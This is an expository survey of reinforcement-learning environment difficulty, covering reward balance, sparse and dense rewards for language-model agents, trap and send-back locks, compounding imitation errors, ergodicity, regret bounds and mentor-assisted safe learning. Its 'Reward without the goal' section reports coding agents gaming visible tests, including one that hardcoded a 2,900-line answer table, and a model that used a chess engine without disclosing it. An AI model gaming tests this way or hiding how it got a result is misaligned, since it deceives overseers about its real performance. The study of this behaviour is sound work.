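To give all environments a common zero point, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed balanced environments, where rewards range from −1 to 1 and an agent that acts at random earns 0 on average. If rewards are never negative, even a random agent's total tends to grow with the number of rounds, so a rising score need not reflect learning. Balance also excludes environments where every agent scores high or every agent scores low. A negative reward need not be a punishment; for an ape, −1 could mean no banana, 0 one banana and 1 two bananas.

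Their example extends the chimpanzee's task of three buttons and three cells by placing a white ball and a black ball in different cells. Pressing the button for the white ball earns 1, the button for the black ball −1, and the remaining button 0. The balls appear in one of four equally likely arrangements. The white ball is in the first cell in two of them, and the black ball is never there, so always pressing the first button earns an average of 1/2 per round. Each of the other buttons matches the white ball in one arrangement and the black ball in two, for an average of −1/4. An agent that presses buttons at random averages (1/2 − 1/4 − 1/4)/3 = 0, so the environment is balanced.

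Balancing environments makes their scores easier to compare but doesn't make them equally difficult. A designer could balance the sparse version of the lock by giving a reward of −1/1,023 for every failed episode. A random agent would then earn 0 on average, but a learner would still need an average of 512.5 episodes.

### Sparse and dense rewards for language-model agents

Developers face the same choice when they train language models to carry out tasks over many steps. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with seven billion parameters on TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. They kept the games the same and changed how often the agent received a reward. They also compared two learning algorithms: PPO, which learns to predict future rewards, and RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the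 others. The untrained model won 29% of games. After 3,000 training episodes, the success rates were:

| Steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (sparse) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

The most frequent rewards helped both algorithms. Rewards of intermediate frequency helped RLOO just as much, but left PPO no better than the untrained model. With only one result for each setting, it is hard to know whether PPO would do as poorly again.

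In SWE-Gym, where agents fix real software, the gap was larger. An eight-billion-parameter model rewarded only for passing every test scored 4.2% after training, up from 4%. With a dense reward, based on the share of tests passed, it scored 22%. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same task, and if they all fail, a yes-or-no reward gives them all the same score. However, Wang and Ammanabrolu say they report SWE-Gym results as the share of tests passed. The dense reward may therefore have trained the agent for the same measure used to evaluate it, and the figures don't show how many more programs passed every test. Dense rewards based on tests written by another language model, GPT-4.1, raised the score to only 9.3%.

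As in the lock, dense rewards seem to matter more in longer tasks. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) removed step-by-step rewards from a search system, and the system's scores fell by 3.91% on average for questions that needed one step of reasoning and by 15.23% for those that needed several.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, separated the effect of how detailed a reward is from the effect of which steps receive credit for it. Their agent handled shop customers' requests by looking up and changing database records. In each of five runs, they collected one set of attempts and used it to train several copies of the agent, so only the reward differed. They updated each copy once, because after that the copies would have collected different data. On new tasks, the untrained agent scored 0.522 out of 1. A yes-or-no reward lowered the average score to 0.484,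 while a graded reward shared equally among all steps raised it to 0.563. Giving most of the credit to steps that visibly changed the database lowered the average to 0.510, and giving most of the credit to random steps did about as badly.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks. A successful attempt needed a chain of five to eight actions, but in 98% of attempts all the visible progress came in a single step, when the agent changed the database. Rewarding only that step gave no credit to the necessary lookups before it. In the lock, by contrast, every correct pull earns its own reward. The experiment isolates the effect of one update well, but it cannot show which reward would work best after full training.

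In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained agents on airline customer service, and their first dense reward hurt performance. Their larger model solved 58% of tasks before training, 68% after training with a sparse reward and 54% after training with the dense one. They attribute 70% of this 14-point gap to the lower learning rate in the dense run. The dense reward also gave 0.3 for each lookup, although lookups were equally common in successful and failed attempts. After they set the lookup reward to zero and made other corrections, the model reached 69.5%.

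### Reward without the goal

Earning the reward can also be much easier than reaching the designer's goal, because an agent may find a way to earn it that the designer didn't intend. The Brief's *Do coding agents actually work or just trick the tests?* (2026) describes SpecBench, a set of 30 programming tasks with some tests that the agents can see and others that they can't. The leading models passed nearly all the visible tests but failed many of the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table that stored the answers to the test cases, which worked for the visible tests but did not do what the designers wanted.

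Newer models may cheat less often. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

Whether an agent has cheated also depends on how its instructions describe the goal. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to play chess against a strong program as a test of "your ability". In all 20 games, the model used the chess engine Stockfish and did not mention it in its final answer. It won 19 and drew one. Hoang points out that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. Hoang then defined the model's own ability as what it could work out by its own reasoning. In five further games, the model read this definition, did not use the engine, and lost.

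## Analysis of early mistakes: how a wrong action changes the remaining problem

Two agents with the same goal in the same environment can soon face different problems, because their actions lead them to different places. An environment can be pictured as a tree with a branch for every action and every response. As an agent acts, it follows one branch and leaves the others behind, and the part of the tree still ahead of it is its subenvironment. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give the simple case of an environment that behaves like μ₁ after one particular first action and like μ₂ after any other. If μ₁ and μ₂ have nothing in common, the complexity of the whole is about the sum of theirs. With 20 bits for μ₁ and 500 for μ₂, the total is about 520 bits, but each agent faces only one of the two parts. Two otherwise identical agents may therefore face problems of 20 and 500 bits because of a first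 action that both chose blindly.

How much an early mistake costs depends on what the environment does after it.

### Counting steps in the three locks

The three versions of the ten-step lock differ only in what follows a wrong pull, so comparing them shows how a mistake's consequences affect difficulty. Suppose the agent can see its position and each lever is equally likely to be correct. A random agent pulls each lever with probability 1/2 every time. A learner with memory guesses at each new position, but it remembers the result and never repeats a mistake.

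In the stay-put lock, the random agent needs an average of two pulls per position, so it reaches the goal in an average of 10 × 2 = 20 steps. The learner remembers a wrong pull, so it needs one pull if its first guess is right and two if it is wrong, an average of 1.5. It therefore takes an average of 15 steps, only a quarter fewer than the random agent.

In the send-back lock, let *E*_k be the average number of steps that the random agent needs to get from position one past position *k*. It first has to get past position *k* − 1, which takes *E*_k−1 steps, and then it pulls a lever. Half the time the pull is wrong and it has to start again from position one, which takes another *E*_k steps on average. Therefore

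*E*_k = *E*_k−1 + 1 + ½*E*_k, which gives *E*_k = 2*E*_k−1 + 2.

Starting from *E*₀ = 0, the values are 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on. The general formula is 2^(*k*+1) − 2, so ten positions take 2,046 steps.

The learner does much better. It needs ten correct pulls even if it never makes a mistake. A wrong guess at position *k* costs it *k* extra steps, one for the wrong pull and *k* − 1 to get back through positions it already knows. Each guess is wrong with probability 1/2, so the average is

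10 + ½(1 + 2 + … + 10) = 10 + 27.5 = 37.5 steps.

In the trap lock without resets, an agent reaches the goal only if its first ten pulls are all correct. The learner and the random agent both have a 1/2^10 = 1/1,024 chance of this, because remembering a mistake helps only if the agent returns to the position where it made it. A learner that falls into the trap at position seven knows the correct lever for seven of the ten positions, but it can't go back to use what it learned.

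| After a wrong pull | Random agent | Learner with a memory |
|---|---|---|
| Stays put | 20 steps | 15 steps |
| Returns to position one | 2,046 steps | 37.5 steps |
| Falls into a trap, no resets | reaches the goal in 1 life in 1,024 | reaches the goal in 1 life in 1,024 |

With 20 positions, the stay-put lock takes the random agent 40 steps and the learner 30. The send-back lock takes the random agent about 2.1 million steps and the learner 125. In the trap lock, each agent succeeds in about one life in a million. For the ten-step lock, the send-back version takes the random agent about 100 times as many steps as the stay-put version, but takes the learner only 2.5 times as many, so the ratio between the two versions also depends on the agent.

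A late mistake can set an agent back further than an early one. In the send-back lock, a wrong guess loses ten steps at position ten but only one at position one. Early mistakes do the most harm when they are permanent and the agent earns reward along the way, because more of the reward is still to come.

Learning algorithms can get the benefit of memory in simple ways. Earlier researchers had concluded that an algorithm that starts with no information needs at least exponential time to reach a goal, as the random agent does in the send-back lock. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that such an algorithm can avoid exponential time if the designer penalizes every action or chooses suitable initial values. With a penalty, actions the agent has tried soon look worse than untried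 ones, so the agent keeps trying new actions instead of wandering.

The 37.5 steps are for an ideal learner that knows how the lock works. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) trained two small neural networks on a ten-state send-back lock with a reward of −1 for every step before the goal. The first network received its current position as input and settled on the correct actions within 30,000 steps. The second received only the list of its previous actions and still failed to reach the goal after 800,000 steps. It had to work out its position from a growing list of actions, while the first network had only ten possible inputs to learn. How much harder a mistake makes the remaining problem therefore depends on what the agent can observe afterwards, as well as on where the mistake takes it.

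### How resets hide a trap

Suppose somebody returns the agent to position one as soon as it falls into the trap, and this doesn't count as a step. The agent then passes through the same positions as in the send-back lock, so the random agent again needs 2,046 steps and the learner 37.5. If these resets aren't counted, you can't tell from the number of steps alone whether a lock has a permanent trap or returns the agent by itself.

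The two locks do differ in how many resets they require. The send-back lock needs none. In the trap lock, the random agent needs 1,023 on average, because it succeeds in one attempt out of 1,024, and the learner needs five, one for each wrong guess. Resetting a simulation takes almost no time or effort, but a robot that falls down the stairs after every wrong turn could need five repairs.

The timing of resets also affects how many steps an agent needs. If the environment resets only after every ten actions, the agent spends the rest of each failed episode in the trap. The learner still needs six episodes on average, but those episodes now take 60 steps, and the random agent needs 10,240 steps.

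Researchers often use locks with traps and resets to study exploration. In the version in Foster and Rakhlin's *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a wrong action ends the episode, so an algorithm that doesn't adapt its exploration has to guess every action correctly in a single attempt. An algorithm that adapts can learn one more action from each failure, but only because there is always another episode. *ReversedQ* (2026) tests learning algorithms on a harder environment with two locks. Any wrong action, and sometimes even a correct one, sends the agent to a state that it can't leave until the next episode returns it to the start.

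Such benchmarks measure how quickly an algorithm learns from many failed attempts, not how well it avoids a fatal mistake on its only attempt. An algorithm may do well at one and badly at the other. A tester who cares about fatal mistakes could report the number of resets next to the number of steps, or give each agent a single life.

### Heaven and hell

In some environments without resets, even an ideal learner can do no better than guess. Marcus Hutter described the simplest example in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The agent can output 0 or 1, and only its first output matters. In environment μ₀, an initial 0 leads to "heaven", where every reward is 1, and an initial 1 leads to "hell", where every reward is 0. In environment μ₁, the outcomes are reversed. Legg presents the same problem as a choice between two unmarked doors with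 no way back.

An agent that knows which environment it is in collects a reward of *T* over a lifetime of *T* steps. An agent that doesn't know must choose its first output without any evidence. If it chooses 0, it earns *T* in μ₀ and nothing in μ₁, and if it chooses 1, the results are reversed, so no single policy can do well in both.

Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. An agent that outputs 0 with probability *p* expects *pT* in μ₀ and (1 − *p*)*T* in μ₁. These add up to *T*, so the lower one is at most *T*/2. More intelligence doesn't help either. Legg points out that every general agent has this failure, so it isn't a flaw in the design of the theoretical agent AIXI.

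Measures of complexity do not capture this. Both environments have very short programs, and each has a very short best policy, "always output 0" or "always output 1". They are among the easiest environments when difficulty is measured by the length of the simplest acceptable policy, even though an agent that has to find that policy by acting gets only one try.

In sequence prediction, unlike in interactive environments, a wrong guess doesn't change what comes next. Ray Solomonoff designed an ideal predictor, which no real computer could run, that considers every program that could have produced the sequence so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. Hutter's bound on its errors implies that, for a sequence with no randomness, it makes at most about 1.4 errors for every bit of the sequence's complexity, plus a constant. For a sequence with 20 bits of complexity, that is at most about 28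 errors plus the constant, however long the sequence continues.

Hutter found no useful bound of this kind for agents that act. One reason is the heaven-and-hell pair, where a single error can deprive the agent of reward for its whole lifetime. But even when every mistake is harmless, an agent can make far more errors than the environment's complexity suggests. Suppose that one of *N* possible outputs always earns a reward and the rest never do. Whatever order the agent tries them in, the correct output may come last, after *N* − 1 errors. If it takes 20 bits to specify the correct output, that is about a million errors instead of 28. Unlike a predictor, which sees the correct symbol after a wrong guess, this agent learns only that its guess was wrong. Hutter concluded that bounds for agents must use some property of the environment besides its complexity, or apply only to restricted classes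 of environments. For example, some general agents provably learn to do well in environments where the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

### How to score an agent that is already in the trap

Hutter also considered a more lenient measure, which compares each action with the best one available at that moment instead of counting all the reward the agent lost. Choosing the wrong door then counts as one error, which Hutter thought fairer to an agent that had too little information to choose correctly. The agent makes no more errors after that, because in hell no action is better than any other. Over a million steps, its error rate is one in a million, even though its total reward is zero.

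The same thing happens with asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent's expected return to approach the best return still available to it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study environments that never restart and note that an agent in a trap meets this standard, since even the best policy would do just as badly from there. Leike and Hutter observe that an agent can satisfy a weaker form of the standard by heading into traps. According to Aslanides's *AIXIjs* (2017), every policy becomes asymptotically optimal once the agent falls into a trap.

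After a fatal mistake, no policy can reach the original goal, so the remaining problem is infinitely difficult by that standard. If policies are instead judged against the best return still available, every policy is acceptable and the problem is trivial. A tester who measures difficulty partway through an episode has to state which standard applies, because otherwise a hopeless position may look easy.

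### Small error rates in long tasks

Most mistakes in real tasks are less extreme than choosing the wrong door, but a small chance of a fatal one adds up over many steps. If each step has a 1% chance of a fatal error, the probability of surviving 100 steps is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

After 1,000 steps it is about 1 in 23,000.

Now suppose that the agent still slips with a probability of 1% per step, but that each slip only takes it off track, and that it has a 20% chance of getting back at every later step. It then takes five steps to recover on average. In the long run, the agent leaves the track as often as it returns to it. If *x* is the share of time it spends on track, then

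0.01*x* = 0.2(1 − *x*), so *x* = 0.2/0.21 ≈ 0.95.

Because the agent can recover from mistakes, it is on track about 95% of the time, whether the task lasts 100 steps or 1,000. It has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake, but a mistake sets it back a few steps instead of making it fail the whole task. An agent that can't recover would need an error rate of about 1 in 2,000 steps to have a 95% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake, and about 1 in 20,000 for 1,000 steps.

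Even rare fatal errors matter if the task is long enough. If one error in ten is fatal and the agent can recover from the rest, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is just under 40%.

These calculations assume that the chance of an error is the same at every step, regardless of what happened earlier. They also assume that an agent that has been off track for 50 steps is as likely to recover as one that has just slipped. On real tasks, agents can do better or worse than these assumptions predict. Suppose that half of all tasks have no chance of a fatal error and the other half have a 2% chance per step. The average is still 1%, but about 57% of agents now survive 100 steps, because the errors are concentrated in the dangerous tasks. Confusion after a slip, however, may make it harder to recover. If the chance of recovery falls from 20% to 2%, the time on track falls from 95% to about 67%.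 An agent's error rate on single steps is therefore not enough to predict its performance on a long task, and for language-model agents one has to measure how errors accumulate.

### Copying an expert

A more general result about compounding errors comes from imitation learning. In its simplest form, behavior cloning, a program learns from records of an expert at work to predict the expert's action in each state. It may predict very well in the states the expert visits. But once the program acts for itself, a single wrong action can take it to a state the expert never visited, and the records don't show what to do there. For example, a program that learned from a careful driver may never have seen the car near the edge of the road.

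Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much this can cost. Suppose that a task lasts *T* steps and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Let *J*(π\*) be the expert's expected total cost and *J*(π) the learner's. If the learner disagrees with the expert with an average probability of ε in the states that the expert visits, then

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε.

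One factor of *T* comes from the number of chances to make a mistake. Over *T* steps, the probability that the learner ever leaves the expert's path is at most *T*ε. The other factor comes from the cost after leaving the path, which is at most *T* because, in the worst case, the learner incurs a cost of 1 at every step. Multiplying *T*ε by *T* gives *T*²ε.

The argument holds even if errors aren't independent, because ε is an average over the whole task and the errors can fall anywhere in it. The loss is greatest when they all come at the beginning. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the learner could have a 10% chance of a mistake at the first step and no chance of one later. If that mistake is permanent, the learner loses all 100 steps, so the expected loss is 10 steps, which equals the bound. Ross and Bagnell give a similar example to show that the bound can't be any lower in general.

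If the errors are instead independent and equally likely at every step, the expected loss is about half as large. With the same ε, a learner that never recovers loses about 4.9 steps out of 100 and about 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the loss. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, as in sequence prediction, the learner would lose 0.1 steps out of 100 and 0.2 out of 200.

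The ability to recover removes most of this growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, asked what a wrong action would cost if the expert took over immediately afterwards. If the extra cost is never more than *u*, and ε is now the learner's error rate in the states that it visits itself, then

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *uT*ε.

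If every step before the goal adds 1 to the loss, the size of *u* differs across the three locks. After a wrong pull, an expert needs one extra step in the stay-put lock and up to ten in the send-back lock. In the trap lock, every remaining step adds to the loss, so *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound grows with *T*² again.

The new bound holds only if the learner makes few errors in the states that its own actions lead to, so the learner needs training in those states. DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, first trains a policy on the expert's records. The policy then acts, and the expert gives the correct action for each state it reaches. DAgger adds these answers to the data and trains the policy again. After several rounds, the data include the situations that follow the learner's own mistakes. In their tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better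 than earlier approaches. It can teach a learner to correct a recoverable mistake, such as drifting to the edge of the road, but it can't help after an irreversible one, such as driving off a cliff.

Later, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) constructed environments in which every learner's errors compound, and showed that in the worst case even methods that can question the expert, such as DAgger, do no better than behavior cloning. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) therefore looked for extra assumptions about the environment, or other ways to collect data, that reduce the growth of error.

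When actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, a learner is nearly always slightly wrong, so what matters is how far it drifts from the expert. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the resulting loss can grow exponentially with the length of the task, which is faster than growth with the square of the length, and that longer demonstrations don't prevent this. For instance, if an unstable system enlarges each deviation by 10% per step, a deviation of one millimeter becomes almost 14 meters after 100 steps.

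## Theorems on recovery: the case for ergodic environments and the case against

No agent can guarantee a good result if its first action leads permanently to a good or bad outcome and it can't know which beforehand, so a proof that an agent will learn has to rule out such choices. The most common way is to assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can always get back to where it was, whatever it has done. With this assumption, researchers can prove that some agents eventually do about as well as possible. But this can take a very long time, and many real environments aren't ergodic.

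### What "ergodic" means

Legg starts from Markov chains, which move from state to state with fixed probabilities and no agent making choices. A chain is irreducible if it can get from every state to every other. It is aperiodic if it has no state that it can return to only in multiples of some number of steps greater than one. A chain that alternates between A and B is irreducible but not aperiodic, because it can return to each state only after an even number of steps. If it is in A now, it will be in A again after a million steps. Giving it a 10% chance of staying in A each time it is there makes it aperiodic. An ergodic chain is both irreducible and aperiodic, so its present state doesn't permanently limit where it can be later.

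A Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain once a fixed policy chooses each action based on the current state. Legg calls the process ergodic if at least one policy turns it into an ergodic chain. Suppose a correct pull at the tenth position of the lock gives the reward and returns the agent to position one, so the task never ends. In the send-back version, an agent that pulls at random keeps visiting all ten positions, and its visits aren't periodic because a wrong pull at position one leaves it there. The send-back lock is therefore ergodic, but the trap lock isn't, because no policy leads out of the trap.

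Some researchers use "ergodic" more strictly and require every policy to reach every state. The send-back lock fails this test, because a policy that always pulls the wrong lever at position one never reaches position two. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, consider the strict version less natural and assume only that the process is communicating, meaning that for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Different pairs may need different policies. With finitely many states, an agent that acts at random will eventually make all of these trips. Such a process is therefore ergodic in Legg's sense unless it is periodic, and periodicity doesn't affect whether a mistake is permanent.

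External resets can make an environment ergodic. Even the trap lock is ergodic if a helper always lifts the agent out of the trap and counts as part of the environment. A robot that learns in such a lock and then works without the helper has moved to a non-ergodic environment, although the levers are the same.

### Why an agent can learn when it can always recover

Legg calls an agent self-optimising in an environment if its future prospects approach those of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Let *V*_t be the agent's expected discounted reward from step *t* onwards, let *V*\*_t be that of the informed agent, and let Γ_t be the total of all the discount factors from step *t* onwards. The condition is that, with probability 1,

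*V*_t / Γ_t − *V*\*_t / Γ_t → 0 as *t* grows.

Without the division by Γ_t, every agent would meet the condition, because both values shrink to zero as the remaining discount factors do. Each agent's value is calculated from its own history. An agent stuck in hell is therefore compared with an informed agent that is in heaven by then, so it is not self-optimising, although it counts as asymptotically optimal.

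Marcus Hutter proved that a single agent can be self-optimising in every ergodic Markov decision process. He also proved that if any agent is self-optimising across a class of environments, so is a Bayesian agent that weighs up all the environments in the class.

Leike explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) why this works when there are finitely many states. Since the agent can always return to any state, it can try every action in every state as often as it needs to. It can therefore learn the whole environment to any chosen accuracy in a fixed number of steps, even if it forgets everything and starts again. If this takes 10,000 steps, plus 100 more to return to a good state, an agent that cares about the next million steps gives up about 1% of the available reward, and one that cares about the next billion gives up about 0.001%.

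The theorem therefore requires an agent that looks further and further ahead as time passes. Under ordinary discounting, the agent's horizon stays fixed. With γ = 0.99, about 99% of the weight always falls on the next 459 steps, so 10,000 steps of exploration are never worthwhile, however long the agent lives. Leike notes that a Bayesian agent with a fixed horizon can fail even in an ergodic environment, where it could recover from mistakes, because it may start out believing that untried actions are too dangerous to test.

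### What recovery time costs

Convergence in the limit says nothing about how much reward the agent loses on the way. Jaksch and colleagues connect that loss to the time it takes to recover, which they measure with the diameter of the environment:

*D* = max over *s* ≠ *s*′ of [ min over π of E(steps from *s* to *s*′ under π) ]

The diameter of an environment is the longest average time needed to get from any state to any other, using the fastest policy for each pair. An environment is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite. The trap lock has an infinite diameter. The send-back lock has a diameter of 9, because an agent that knows the levers needs nine steps to get from position one to position ten, and no trip takes longer.

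A learner's regret is the reward it misses compared with the best policy. After *T* steps, the regret is *T*ρ\* minus the rewards the learner has collected, where ρ\* is the highest possible average reward per step. The best policy's reward is measured along its own path, so a learner can't lower its regret by entering a state from which no policy could earn more.

Their algorithm, UCRL2, is optimistic: among all the Markov decision processes that fit its observations reasonably well, it picks the one that would allow the highest average reward and follows the best policy for it. The agent then either earns a lot of reward or learns something that narrows the range of possibilities. It makes a new plan whenever the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled. Optimism does limited harm here because the agent can get back from a disappointing state in at most about *D*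 steps. But an optimistic agent facing the two unmarked doors will walk through one of them, because nothing it has seen rules out heaven on the other side.

With *S* states, *A* actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Jaksch and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret of UCRL2 ≤ 34 *D* *S* √(*A* *T* log(*T*/δ)).

They also proved that no algorithm can avoid a certain loss. For any algorithm there is an environment of the given size and diameter in which

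expected regret ≥ 0.015 √(*D* *S* *A* *T*),

provided that *S* and *A* are at least 10, *D* is at least 20 log_*A* *S* and *T* is at least *DSA*.

For 100 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 40 and a million steps, the lower bound is 0.015 × 200,000 = 3,000, so every learner loses at least 3,000 units of reward in the worst environment of this kind. With a diameter of 160, it loses at least 6,000. Quadrupling the recovery time thus doubles the lower bound but quadruples UCRL2's upper bound, and the true effect on the worst-case loss lies somewhere between doubling and quadrupling.

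The upper bound shows how regret grows but is too loose to predict its size. In the same example with δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.8 billion for a million steps, although no learner can lose more than a million units in that time. The bound falls below the number of steps only after about six trillion steps.

The diameter also doesn't capture everything that makes an environment hard. The stay-put lock has a diameter of 9 too, because an agent can go back one position only by going forward through the goal and around again. Both bounds are therefore the same for the two locks, although a random agent needs about 100 times as many steps in the send-back version. The diameter measures how long trips take for an agent that already knows the way. It also doesn't depend on the rewards, so a remote room with no reward can raise it to 1,000. Jaksch and colleagues report that Peter Bartlett and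 Ambuj Tewari replaced the diameter with a smaller number, based on how much total reward an agent loses by starting in a bad state. In both locks, an agent at position one is only 0.9 units worse off than one at position ten. But the learner has to know an upper limit on this number in advance; otherwise the bound is weaker.

### Recovering reward without returning to a state

An agent that can't see the full state, or whose environment depends on its whole history, may never be in the same situation twice. It makes little sense to ask whether it can return to one. Leike asks instead whether it can get back to a situation that is just as valuable. Let *V*\*(*h*) be the best expected return after history *h*, again divided by the discount that remains, and let *h*_t be the history just before step *t*. An environment is recoverable if

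max over π of | E_π\*[*V*\*(*h*_t)] − E_π[*V*\*(*h*_t)] | → 0 as *t* grows,

where π\* is the optimal policy. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) The formula compares an agent that has acted optimally from the start with one that has followed the worst policy until step *t* and only then begins to act optimally. In a recoverable environment, the bad start matters less and less the later the switch comes. A traveler on an endless road who never sees the same place twice can be in a recoverable environment, as long as every new stretch offers as much as the ones already missed.

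Whether an environment is recoverable depends partly on the discounting. Suppose recovering from a mistake takes ten steps without reward, and every step after that gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.95, the delay reduces the value by 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, whether it happens at step 100 or step one million. Because this loss never shrinks, the environment isn't recoverable. Leike suggests a discount of e^(−√*t*)/√*t* for step *t*, which makes the agent look further ahead as it gets older. The same delay then reduces the value by about 39% at step 100 but only 0.5% at step one million.

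Leike proved that in recoverable environments, an agent that is asymptotically optimal on average also has sublinear regret, meaning its average loss per step goes to zero. The result requires a discount that is always positive and never rises, and a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. Recoverability matters because an agent can otherwise achieve asymptotic optimality by falling into a trap. Without traps, an agent that does well from its current situation also does well overall.

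One agent that meets the condition uses Thompson sampling. It picks an environment at random, according to how probable each one is given its experience, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. The true environment need not be Markov or fully observable, but it must be among the countably many that the agent considers. The theorem gives no rate, so the average loss may take arbitrarily long to become small. Leike says that reasonably fast convergence cannot be guaranteed for general environments.

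### Recoverable and still hopelessly slow

In the environment Legg calls a needle in a haystack, one of *N* buttons always gives a reward and the others never do. This environment is ergodic in every sense, since it has only one state and a wrong press wastes only one step. Even so, the number of presses needed to find the right button grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to name it. At 20 bits, an agent needs about 524,000 presses on average. The bounds of Jaksch and colleagues reflect this difficulty, but only because they contain the number of actions rather than the number of bits needed to name one.

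Legg also wanted to show that agents can be self-optimising in a less artificial case, repeated games. These aren't ergodic by Legg's definition, because the opening position comes up only at the start of each game and so recurs at fixed intervals. Legg therefore treats each complete list of moves as one action, which turns the repeated game into a bandit. In a bandit, named after slot machines, each action, or arm, has fixed chances of reward that don't depend on the past. Bandits are ergodic, so the theorem applies.

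But a game with ten moves and four actions per move has 4^10 = 1,048,576 arms. At one game per minute, trying each arm once takes two years. Treated as a bandit, the ten-step lock has 1,024 arms, and the agent must again search blindly through all the sequences, whereas an agent that observes its position needs only six episodes on average.

The conversion also changes what counts as optimal, because the agent must choose its whole list of moves before the game begins. If a game shows ten random digits and gives the agent a point for copying each one, a player who looks at the digits earns 10 points, while any fixed list earns 1 on average. An agent self-optimising in the bandit converges to the best list, which can be much worse than the best way to play.

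### Environments that give no second chance

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object to testing agents only in ergodic environments. They consider this quite restrictive, because many real environments give no second chance. They also think environments that always give a second chance are easier to learn and succeed in, and expect agents in them to become greedier and less reflective.

No experiment or proof is given for the claim about greed, but a small calculation supports it. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors and picks the wrong one half the time unless it first spends 20 steps inspecting them. If a wrong door wastes 10 steps, a hasty agent loses 5 steps on average and a careful one loses 20. If the agent can't return from a wrong door and 1,000 steps remain, the hasty agent loses 500 steps on average and the careful one still loses 20. A test that uses only the first kind of door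 correctly ranks the hasty agent higher for that environment, but the ranking is wrong for the second kind.

Testers still have good reason to dislike traps, because once an agent falls into one, nothing it does affects its score and the rest of the test is wasted. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore allow permanent mistakes but require that the agent can always still affect its reward. They call a deterministic environment *n*-actions reward-sensitive if, after every possible sequence of actions, there are two continuations of the same length, at most *n* steps long, that lead to different total rewards.

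Many ordinary games fail this test. In draughts (checkers), a player can reach a position where every move loses against a good opponent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest changing the scoring so that, for example, losing after 45 moves scores higher than losing after 25. They also recommend a small *n*, since a large one would allow an environment to give no reward for thousands of steps. With *n* = 1, some choice must affect the next reward, as in the task with the chimpanzee and the ball.

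Reward-sensitivity with a small *n* doesn't guarantee that an agent can recover from a mistake. The send-back lock that runs forever is 10-actions reward-sensitive, because an agent at position one needs ten correct pulls before its total reward can differ from that of an agent that fails. The trap lock isn't reward-sensitive for any *n*. But if the designer puts two levers in the trap, one that gives 0.01 per pull and one that gives nothing, the trap lock becomes 2-actions reward-sensitive, since even an agent at position one can fall in and then choose between the two levers. It then meets the condition with a smaller *n* than the send-back lock, although a single mistake still puts the goal permanently out of reach.

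Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention that one could also require a minimum difference between the two totals, such as the full range of a single reward. In the altered trap, a difference of 1 takes 100 pulls, so the lock passes only if *n* is at least 100. Requiring a minimum makes the condition more meaningful, but the condition still helps the tester more than the learner. If hell had the same two levers, an agent that chose the wrong door would still lose at least 0.99 per step forever, and no policy could be sure of avoiding this. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe present the restriction as practical, and don't claim that agents can learn to do well in every environment that satisfies it.

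### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

To guarantee good results in environments with traps, we have to give the agent something in place of the ability to recover. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give it a mentor in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The agent can ask for help at any step, and the mentor shows what they would do in the current state. In the trap lock, an agent that asks once at each of the ten positions learns all the levers without a mistake. Without help, it would reach the goal in only one life out of 1,024.

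Real agents rarely see exactly the same state twice, so they can't ask the mentor about every state. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as safe in a similar one, and that the risk grows at most in proportion to the distance between them. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably holds for a 3.1 mm spot. The agent must be able to tell how far the current state is from those it has asked about, but it doesn't need a complete map of which states are alike.

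The agent uses the mentor's past answers to predict what the mentor would do. If the mentor has chosen the predicted action in a state close enough to the current one, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks the mentor and follows the answer. To improve its predictions, it also occasionally asks at random.

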